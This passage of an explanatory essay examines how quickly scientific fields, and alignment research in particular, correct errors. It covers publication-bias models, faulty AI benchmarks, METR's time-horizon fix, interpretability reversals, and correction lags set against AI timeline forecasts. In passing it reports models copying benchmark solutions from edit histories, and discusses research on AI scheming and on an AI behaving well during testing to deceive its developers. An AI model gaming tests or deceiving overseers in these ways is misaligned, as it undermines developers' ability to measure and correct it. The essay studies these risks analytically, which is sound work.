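| Negative | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Positive | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Positive | 27 to 4 | 87% |

Another seven papers in the same proportion would raise readers' belief in the claim to 99.8%. If journals had published all 25 original experiments, the same readers would have put the chance that the claim was true at about 1 in 39,000. Nobody in this example cheats, and the only careless reasoning is the failure to allow for unpublished work.

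The outcome depends on whether the average published result moves belief up or down. For a false claim, belief rises on average as long as

α × ln[(1 − β)/α] > ρ × (1 − α) × ln[(1 − α)/β].

In this example the two sides are equal when ρ is about 0.4, so journals would have to publish more than roughly 40% of negative results for further research to count against the claim. Below that level, more research entrenches the error.

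Stricter standards of proof don't solve the problem. If the field accepted the claim only at 99.9% certainty and rejected it only at 0.1%, it would reject this false claim less than one time in a thousand. A stricter standard makes the result depend less on luck and more on the average direction of the evidence, which here favors the false claim. Nissen and colleagues find that when α is 0.25 and journals publish fewer than about 30% of negative results, stricter standards make false facts more common.

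A publication rate of 10% for negative results is close to the rate in a comparison that Nissen and colleagues cite. Among 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US drug regulator, 37 of the 38 positive studies were published as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative studies were published as negative. Research on candidate genes shows a similar pattern. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed a decade of psychiatric studies on how genes interact with the environment and found that 96% of the first published studies of an effect were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

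The model also suggests why some errors escape this trap. As a claim gains support, a negative result becomes more surprising and easier to publish. When Nissen and colleagues let the publication rate for negative results rise with belief in the claim, the field accepted far fewer false claims. OPERA is an extreme case, since physicists in 2012 were eager to see any new measurement of neutrino speed, even an ordinary one. This effect could not help correct the positivity ratio, because nobody was running the relevant check.

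The model only partly explains lags. It counts papers rather than years, so it doesn't measure how long a false belief takes to form. It also stops once researchers accept or reject a claim. Nissen and colleagues expect some later correction, because a false fact will eventually conflict with other facts, and a result that resolves the conflict is easy to publish. The chromosome count suggests that this can take a long time if few other facts are connected to the false one. In reality, researchers may also lose interest in a claim before they accept or reject it.

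McElreath and Smaldino (2018), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that withholding some negative results can help a field. In their model, researchers study many hypotheses at once, and readers judge each one by its tally, the number of published positive results minus published negative ones. Nissen and colleagues object that a tally discards information. If false positives are very rare and misses are common, three positive and four negative results are strong evidence for a claim, while a single negative result is weak evidence against it, yet both give a tally of −1.

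The disagreement is narrower for error correction, because both models support publishing results that would correct an existing error. The negative results that McElreath and Smaldino would sometimes withhold are mostly about new hypotheses, which no one yet believes. They find that withholding failed replications of published claims makes the literature less reliable, unless more than half of all tests of false hypotheses come out positive, which is unlikely.

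### What enters a field after a leading scientist dies

Neither model includes powerful people with a stake in the answer. The physicist Max Planck thought such people were decisive, and wrote that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at an average age of 61, and compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

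After a star's death, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Within five years this increase had made up for the collaborators' decline. Most of it came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Their papers dealt with its central topics, but drew on newer research from elsewhere and were less likely to build on the star's own work. Non-collaborators also published about 38% more papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% in biomedicine, but no more that ended up in the least-cited quarter.

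Stars seem to have kept outsiders away without actively blocking them. Only six of the 452 had sat on a federal funding panel or edited a journal in their last five years. The increase was larger when the star had been especially accomplished, so Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase seemed smaller in tightly knit subfields and where the star's collaborators held influential positions, although many of these differences were inconclusive.

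The study doesn't show that the newcomers corrected anyone's mistakes. Azoulay and colleagues say that the new papers need not contradict what the subfield believed, and an indirect measure of disruption suggested that they mostly added to it. The study is better evidence about how errors are detected than about how corrections are accepted. If outsiders are most likely to notice an error, and a star's presence discourages them from entering, then errors close to the star's work will probably last longer. This inference is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

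Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier studies found little evidence for Planck's claim that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas. Continental drift fits that finding. J. Tuzo Wilson, one of the founders of plate tectonics, opposed drift until around 1960, and much of the profession changed its mind within a few years of seeing the magnetic evidence.

### Measuring when a field agrees

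Researchers usually date a theory's acceptance using historians' accounts or the memories of those involved. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, tried to date it from citations alone. Papers in a contested literature tend to fall into camps that cite their own side more than the other. Shwed and Bearman treat the literature as a network of papers joined by citations and measure how much these divisions matter to its structure. The divisions matter less as consensus forms. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, they applied the method to six claims that scientists now regard as settled, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. They also applied it to questions contested at the time, such as whether mobile phones cause cancer.

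*Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman's later reply to critics, describes three paths that a literature can take. In climate research, answers quickly led to new questions. Research on smoking in the 1950s kept returning to the same questions. In research on autism and vaccines, scientists kept answering irrelevant criticism from outside the field. Scientists can therefore keep publishing on a question long after any real scientific doubt about it has ended, so counting papers is a poor way to tell whether they still disagree.

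Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that the method does not separate approving citations from hostile ones. Two camps that constantly attack each other's papers could look like a single community. A more important limit for error correction is that the method detects agreement whether or not the agreed claim is true. Biologists agreed for decades that humans have 48 chromosomes, and their citations would presumably have shown that agreement. The method could still measure how long scientists took to accept corrections to many ordinary claims, provided the date on which each error was shown comes from another source.

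### Whether a late retraction can spread better than an early one

Even after a field has accepted a correction, the correction has to reach everyone who believed the original claim. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2021) models this process and finds that a delayed retraction can leave fewer people with the false belief. In the simulation, one person starts with a false belief, another gets the retraction, and the rest have heard nothing. At each step two people meet at random. The false belief always passes to someone who has heard nothing, but the retraction passes only to someone who already holds the false belief, because nobody else is interested in it.

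If people keep sharing what they know forever, the retraction eventually reaches every believer. But if people stop passing on news after a while, they may stop sharing a retraction that arrives too early before it reaches many believers, while one that arrives later spreads quickly. In a population of 100 with one believer and one person who knows of the retraction, the chance that these two meet at the next step is 1 in 4,950. If 90 people already hold the false belief, the chance that the retraction spreads at the next step is 1 in 55.

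The result depends on people losing interest in the retraction after a limited time and hearing of it mainly by word of mouth. LaCroix and colleagues point out that if a journal or search engine kept displaying the retraction, the model would come close to the version in which every false belief disappears. The model also assumes that everyone who hears a retraction accepts it. That assumption is reasonable for a fabricated drug trial but poor for the candidate-gene dispute, in which researchers disagreed for years about what the evidence showed.

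The choice of outcome matters just as much. Delaying a retraction increases the final share of people with the right belief, but it generally also increases the number who ever hold the false belief and the average time they hold it. When other work depends on the error, a retraction that spreads well only after the deadline is no use.

Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested a related prediction on real papers. In the model, delay helps a correction only because it lets the false claim become widely known, so retractions of well-known papers should work better. They matched 5,256 retracted papers with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had the same number of citations, and followed both groups for five years. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more citations it lost afterwards compared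 with its matches. The pattern was weaker for proportional losses, which did not differ significantly between papers with more than 30 earlier citations and those with 9 to 30. Retractions of highly cited papers also got more attention online.

These results support the idea that a retraction spreads better when more people know the original claim. They don't show that an editor who already knows a paper is wrong should wait to retract it, because a paper can become famous in a month or stay obscure for ten years. When Memon and colleagues analyzed online attention, the time from publication to retraction made no significant difference after they accounted for citations and other factors, which is consistent with the model.

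## How quickly alignment research has found its own mistakes

Alignment research is too young to have made errors that lasted for decades. Most work on aligning large language models dates from after 2020, and its best-known mistakes lasted between one and twenty months. Many of them were mistakes in measuring how capable a model is or interpreting its internal signals. Developers use such results to judge whether a model is safe to release, so these mistakes can affect their decisions.

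### Tests with faulty answer keys

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI models. In SWE-bench, a benchmark published in October 2023, models repair code in response to bug reports from 12 open-source software projects. A repair counts as correct only if it passes tests the model has not seen. Some of these tests rejected correct repairs, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and published a filtered set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024.

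OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the benchmark to the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Under that policy, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key component of the "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models, so a wrong score could affect a judgment about safety.

The filtered set still contained many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed.

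Those roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models from several companies had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that it considered almost impossible. Faulty tests lowered the scores and leaked answers raised them, so nobody could tell what the models would have scored on a sound test.

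OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation less than eight months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 public problems are broken too. Some of the tests are too strict, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass.

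The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the new benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. But correcting the earlier faulty test had helped this one spread. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard would track the benchmark, partly to inform discussions of AI safety.

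Mathematics benchmarks had similar trouble. In November 2024 the research organization Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written and checked by mathematicians. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags and found more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the corrected version of June 12 revised 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350. It took eighteen months to detect the errors in the oldest problems and another month to correct them.

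*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found errors on a similar scale. Experts re-graded the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark from January 2025. After they corrected the grading and excluded flawed questions, the average score of a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 47% to 79%. They also audited 152 cases from three other physics benchmarks, drawn from public sources, and traced 148 to faults in the questions or the grading and four to the models.

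These errors probably lasted so long because a problem with a wrong answer key looks like a hard problem as long as models fail both. In 2024 models solved so few FrontierMath problems that a faulty key hardly affected their scores. As models improve, faulty problems make up more of the remaining failures, and people start to question them. OpenAI began its audit because progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. Most of these faults made models look weaker than they were, so a safety test meant to warn of a dangerous capability may understate it until models are already good at the task.

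### A mistake in the time-horizon estimates

The fastest correction on record in this area came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If *t* is that time, METR models the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))).

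Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which p = 0.5, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits *h* and β to the model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks.

Until March 3, 2026, the calculation also contained a penalty on β², which METR (2026) describes as a mistake. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat, which can lengthen the estimated time horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 4^(1/0.7), or 7.2 hours, if β is 0.7, but 10.1 hours if β is 0.6. Failures on long tasks would show which curve is right, but METR has few tasks long enough for the strongest models to fail. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

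METR had released its new Time Horizon 1.1 estimates on January 29, so the error in those figures lasted 33 days. The mistake itself may be older, because METR's account doesn't include the date the penalty entered the calculation.

The mistake was also small compared with the remaining uncertainty. METR reports that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would reduce recent horizons by up to 35%. It thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, had a horizon of about 12 hours on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. METR could fix the penalty quickly because it was plainly wrong and easy to remove, but nobody can settle as quickly which tasks represent real work.

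The January release had itself corrected older work. METR published its first estimates in March 2025, using 170 tasks. For the new version, it removed 15 of those tasks and changed 53, together 40% of the original set (METR, 2026). Most of these tasks had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. METR also added 73 tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These changes in the estimates come partly from the new tasks, so they don't measure the size of the original error alone.

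Readers also continued to misunderstand the results. Nine months after the original paper, one of its main authors complained in METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the estimates. Some also thought that a two-hour horizon meant an AI could work alone for two hours. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now addresses this misunderstanding and has a dated list of changes that includes the March correction.

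### Claims about what happens inside models

Three older cases are closer to the core of alignment research because they concern methods for finding out what a model knows or intends. In each, the original measurements largely held up, and the mistake was in what people expected from them.

In February 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues published *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a sentence about, for example, the location of the Space Needle, scrambled its internal representation of the subject, and then restored the original signals one at a time. The signals that brought back the right answer showed where the model handled the fact. They called this causal tracing and used the results to choose where to edit facts in the model. Eleven months later, in January 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing identifies the best place to edit.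 They found that the tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would work best, and that edits elsewhere often succeeded.

In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find out which statements a language model represents as true without relying on its answers. Their method searches the model's internal signals for a pattern that has opposite values for a statement and its negation, since only one of them can be true. A year later Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, showed that many patterns unrelated to truth meet the same condition. When they added one of two irrelevant words to the end of each statement, the method often detected which word had been added instead of whether the statement was true, the same weakness as in the hypothetical lie detector that measured length.

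The third case concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal signals into thousands of separate features. In autumn 2023 two groups, one of them at Anthropic, found that people could interpret many of these features. Safety researchers hoped the features would help them catch deception or harmful intent. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that simpler detectors were better at recognizing harmful requests, and said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. This correction is harder to date because the original papers didn't promise a working detector and some researchers still find the method useful. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Google DeepMind later announced that it was pulling back from some of its work on the inner workings of models.

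### The lags and how the cases were chosen

The table lists these corrections from the newest claim to the oldest. The third column gives the date someone publicly showed the error or repaired it.

| Claim or product | Published | Corrected | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro as a replacement test, recommended by OpenAI | February 2026 | By October 2026 | Under 8 months |
| METR's revised time horizons | January 2026 | March 2026 | 33 days |
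| METR's original task set | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Physics answers in Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | September 2026 | 20 months |
| FrontierMath problems and answers | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| Original SWE-bench | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months |
| Usefulness of sparse autoencoders for detecting harm | Autumn 2023 | March 2025 | About 17 months |
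| Unsupervised discovery of a model's knowledge | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 months |
| Causal tracing as a guide to editing | February 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |

Half of these lags are eleven months or less. The medical claims that Tatsioni and colleagues studied all stood for at least seven years before a major trial refuted them. A medical trial has to wait for patients to fall ill, whereas a researcher can often rerun an experiment on a language model in days. Claims that are easy to test aren't always corrected quickly, as the positivity ratio case showed, but in the alignment cases many people also had the means and a reason to check.

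The ten cases are well known and have clear dates for both the error and its correction, and choosing such cases favors quick corrections. Like the retraction data, the sample omits undetected errors and is censored, because a claim from January 2026 can appear in the table only if someone corrected it within nine months. Faulty answer keys are also overrepresented, because an expert can prove that an answer is wrong, while a mistaken belief about how a model will behave in new circumstances is much harder to prove wrong. The typical lag for all errors in the field is therefore probably longer than a year, though nobody knows by how much.

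The dates also show little about how widely corrections were adopted. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page carried the label "Flawed", which warns readers who still consult the scores. The many earlier announcements and forecasts that relied on those scores have no similar label.

Unauthorized actions by AI agents don't belong in this table, even when the developer is slow to notice them. They are operational failures, and the delay shows how well the developer monitored its systems. They become research errors only if someone had published a claim that the system would not behave that way, or that the monitoring would catch it.

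### A small field that publishes quickly

Alignment research finds its mistakes quickly partly because researchers publish outside peer review. They post results on preprint servers, company blogs and the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where critics can reply within hours. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, told the publication Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers very long in this field. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have handed their reviewing to chatbots that a leading conference condemned the practice.

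The drawback is that the people who reply often already agree. Transformer describes a community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often share funders, offices and homes. New members of the Alignment Forum must first earn the trust of existing ones. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside academia gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual machine-learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write papers for them, and they were too busy. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to the field keep rediscovering existing methods.

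Christopher Summerfield and colleagues make a more pointed version of this criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in the animals, relied heavily on anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They see similar habits in work on scheming. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they add that most of the papers were written by a small, overlapping set of authors from a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. Researchers who are worried about rogue AI may therefore read too much into what a model does.

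The ape studies give a rough idea of how long such an error can last. In 1969 Allen and Beatrix Gardner reported that a chimpanzee named Washoe had learned to communicate in signs. The main reversal came ten years later, when Herbert Terrace studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. The recordings already existed, but no one had been willing to examine them closely with a less flattering explanation in mind.

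The comparison is limited because a chimpanzee takes years to train and few laboratories had one, whereas thousands of people can put the same question to the same language model. An outsider who suspects that a leading prompt caused a model's apparent scheming can change the prompt and see whether the behavior persists. Summerfield and colleagues want stricter evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

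Commercial pressure may matter more than the closeness of the community. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an internal review of papers dealt mostly with how they would make the company look. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's future benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Both accounts come from unnamed people at one company, so they don't establish how common the practice is. If it is common, it would act like the filter on negative results in Nissen and colleagues' model and strengthen the argument for giving refutations their own publication track.

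The table contains some evidence in the field's favor. In five of the ten cases, the organization that had published or recommended the work publicly corrected it. Those organizations could have kept quiet, and two of them, METR and Epoch AI, revised figures on which their reputations partly rest. But a group finds a coding mistake or a wrong answer more easily than a mistaken assumption that all its members share. Outsiders are more likely to question such an assumption, and a field that is hard to enter will get fewer outsiders.

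### When a test would come too late

All ten errors in the table concerned AI systems that already existed, so critics could check each claim against the system. Some claims in alignment are about systems that don't exist yet. For example, a developer might believe that a training method that keeps today's models honest will still work on a model much more intelligent than its supervisors. Researchers can collect indirect evidence, but they can't test the claim directly until the more capable model exists, and by then a failure may be impossible to undo.

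Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think this makes the ordinary scientific process useless for the most important question. The book's companion website addresses the point in *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. They argue that scientists normally settle on wrong theories first and give them up only when evidence forces them to. For example, scholars believed for centuries that the Sun circles the Earth, until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter. With superintelligence, they say, the evidence that a favorite theory was wrong would be an AI that destroys humanity, and nobody would be left to find a better theory.

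Yudkowsky and Soares think extra time does little good by itself. In their view, a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough to solve the problem, but three hundred years of theorizing without being able to build such systems and see what happens would very likely produce the wrong answer. If they are right, shortening the correction lag from a year to a month would help with many smaller errors but would not fix the fatal one.

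The example from astronomy doesn't quite support the conclusion. Jupiter's moons showed that some bodies don't circle the Earth, but that was compatible with Tycho Brahe's theory, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled the Earth. Astronomers eventually rejected that theory too, using better instruments and more precise predictions rather than experiments on planets. Alignment researchers might likewise learn a lot by examining weaker models closely. But Galileo could observe Jupiter itself, whereas there is no superintelligence to examine, so the dispute is over how much weaker models have in common with superintelligent ones.

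John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* is more specific about what could go wrong. Engineers usually build something, see what fails, and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this process works for AI, so he looks for conditions under which it would fail. Two were already familiar. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right without a second try, or an AI might behave well during testing to deceive its developers.

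Wentworth considers other failures more certain, and they don't require a brilliant or deceptive AI. One is that training can hide problems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce highly rated answers. This removes faults that the raters notice but favors faults that they consistently miss, so the remaining problems become harder to see. Wentworth thinks this happens even with weak models.

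Another failure is not knowing what to ask. In his example, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans with everyone. The owner never thinks to ask whether someone could turn the generator into a bomb. Asking an AI for warnings might not help. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder that the powder would explode, and another told him that it had some harmless magical use, he could not tell which to believe. People have the same problem when they choose human experts, because they can't easily tell good experts from bad ones in a subject they know little about.

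Short tests also miss harms that appear slowly. Leaded gasoline solved a real problem with engines, but a laboratory test would not have revealed what it did to people over decades. Wentworth also cites a difficulty raised by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Trial and error can show which arguments persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for her would help create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure that. An AI developer who optimizes what is easy to measure may see those measurements steadily improve while the thing people care about gets worse.

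In most of these failures, no one would detect the error, so no one could demonstrate or correct it. But researchers can study some of them in present systems. For example, they can test whether human ratings hide faults by planting a known fault in a model, training the model on ratings, and checking whether the fault is still there. The essay doesn't estimate how likely its conditions are. It argues that people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails, which could be good advice even if those cases were unlikely.

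### The case for learning step by step

Several researchers think that alignment has proved more forgiving than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. He argues that people can fail at alignment many times, survive, and learn from each failure. This is true only if no new model suddenly gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. He argues that none will, because new models need enormous capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

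Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, also argues that companies can improve their safeguards as they go, because they release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. They can also practice on failures they create on purpose. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger works with "model organisms", models in which researchers deliberately produce bad behavior to study it and test remedies. The term comes from biology, where it refers to fruit flies and other species used in research. Model organisms give researchers feedback before a real system fails.

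This optimism has changed some estimates of the risk. David Dalrymple, a program director at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. This is one person's judgment, and 5–8% is still a very high probability of extinction.

Garriga-Alonso's reasons apply more to a sudden takeover than to hidden errors. If a company needs billions of dollars and many months to train a model, one system is less likely to leap far ahead of the others. But if every company trains its models in much the same way, the models could all share a fault that none of the companies' tests detects. Smooth progress is also less reassuring if the danger depends on a threshold. A model's ability to deceive its supervisors could improve gradually for years and have no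 consequences until it was good enough to succeed.

Leike acknowledged to Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because their models aren't really superhuman yet. When a model writes a short program or summarizes a document, a person can check the result. Once models do work that no human can evaluate, people will need other AI systems to help them judge it, and an error in those systems could hide an error in the model they are checking. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the basic methods for this kind of supervision have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to start breaking down once models are well beyond human ability.

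Both sides therefore accept that present models can expose many mistakes and that the hardest test is still ahead. They disagree about how gradually models will approach it. If each generation of models is only slightly harder to supervise than the last, researchers may see a method begin to fail while they can still replace it. They would also have to recognize the failure and act before the next generation arrives. METR's estimates of time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after its first paper on them, and most of the corrections in the table took longer than that.

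## Setting correction lags against AI timelines

A correction lag of one year is short if the deadline is twenty years away but far too long if it is six months away. As of December 2026, forecasts of very capable AI range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are predicting different events.

### The range of forecasts

Some of the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather use only automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI will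 be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The group had recently expected these systems to arrive later. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly. Lifland moved his median date for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027, according to a post quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

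The main reason for the change was a report that METR published on November 5, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. METR guessed that using AI in research accounted for about 80% of the current speedup. Both figures are very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, because the evidence might help other developers move faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes an Anthropic co-founder admitting that the removal makes METR's work harder to check. Outsiders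 may need a long time to find out if the estimate is wrong.

Lifland and colleagues extrapolated from the new data in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them use figures from the same company. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

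AI companies also have short timelines. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, though it gave no probability of meeting that target. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that one or two more years of improvement at the established rate would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Larger panels expect a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a system that beats nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If they do agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050,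 with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. Because the experts' dates assume agreement before 2100, they must be multiplied by the 80% chance of agreement to get the overall chance, which is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are rough because the panel answered two separate questions.

The wording of a survey question can change forecasts of AI timelines by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 1,580 AI researchers answered a survey by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers were 56 years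 apart.

### Why a forecast is not a deadline

None of these dates is the last date on which a correction can still change what developers build or deploy. Zvi distinguishes between the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, and a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the closest to a deadline, but nobody in these surveys forecast it.

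The deadline for correcting some errors may come before the forecast capability arrives. Suppose a company uses a flawed method to train a superhuman AI researcher, then lets that system design its successors. The flaw could spread through every later generation, so the company should correct it before handing over the work. Lifland and colleagues warn against using a misaligned researcher to improve AI for this reason. The deadline may come years later for errors that the developer can still undo after release.

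The expert panel's AGI date also depends on when the panelists agree that AGI exists, which could be well after a company has built it. Forecasts also depend on people's decisions. For example, the AI Futures forecast for 2027 assumes no major deliberate slowdown, so a successful slowdown would make it wrong without showing that its reasoning was bad. For all these reasons, it is better to try several deadlines than to pick one.

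### How much error would be left

The calculations that follow are an illustration, with round numbers in place of measurements. They start with a set of errors that researchers have already published. They also assume that every uncorrected error has the same chance of correction in any given month, however old it is. Half of the errors then disappear during each median lag. If the median lag is h years and the deadline is T years away, the share left at the deadline is

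2^(−T/h).

With a median lag of one year, 100 errors shrink to 50 after one year, 25 after two and about three after five.

The table compares three median lags. One year is close to the eleven-month median for the well-known alignment mistakes, a sample that probably makes the field look faster at correcting errors than it is. Wikipedia's editors took a median of 3.68 years to repair citations of retracted papers. Twenty years is a pessimistic assumption, closer to how long the theories that lasted for decades went uncorrected. No study of individual papers or claims has measured a median that long.

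| Years to deadline | Forecast with a similar date | Left if h = 1 | Left if h = 3.68 | Left if h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superhuman AI researcher, Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 83% | 97% |
| 5 | | 3% | 39% | 84% |
| 15 | Machines better and cheaper at every task, AI Impacts | Under 0.01% | 6% | 59% |
| 23 | AGI, if it comes before 2100, Forecasting Research Institute | Under 0.01% | 1% | 45% |

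If the correction lag is one year, whether the field can correct its errors in time depends almost entirely on whether the deadline is one year away or five. A twenty-year lag would leave almost half of the errors uncorrected in 2050, so even the longer timelines would not give the field enough time.

The formula also shows how fast correction would have to be. To leave no more than a share r of the errors, the median lag must be at most

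h = T / log₂(1/r).

For only 10% of errors to remain uncorrected after four years, the median lag must be about 1.2 years. A field with a lag of twenty years would have to cut it 17-fold, while a field with a lag of 3.68 years would have to cut it threefold. A field with a lag of one year would not have to cut it. People who agree about the deadline can therefore disagree about whether alignment research has to change, because they assume different current lags. If the deadline is one year away, the required lag is less than four months. Among the alignment cases described earlier, only METR's correction of its time-horizon estimates was clearly that fast.

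### When nobody knows the deadline

Using the average deadline in the formula underestimates the share of errors left uncorrected. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one year away or nine, for an average of five. With a median lag of one year, 50% of errors would remain at the early deadline and 0.2% at the late one. The expected share is therefore about 25%, compared with 3% for a deadline known to be five years away. Nearly all of that 25% comes from the early deadline.

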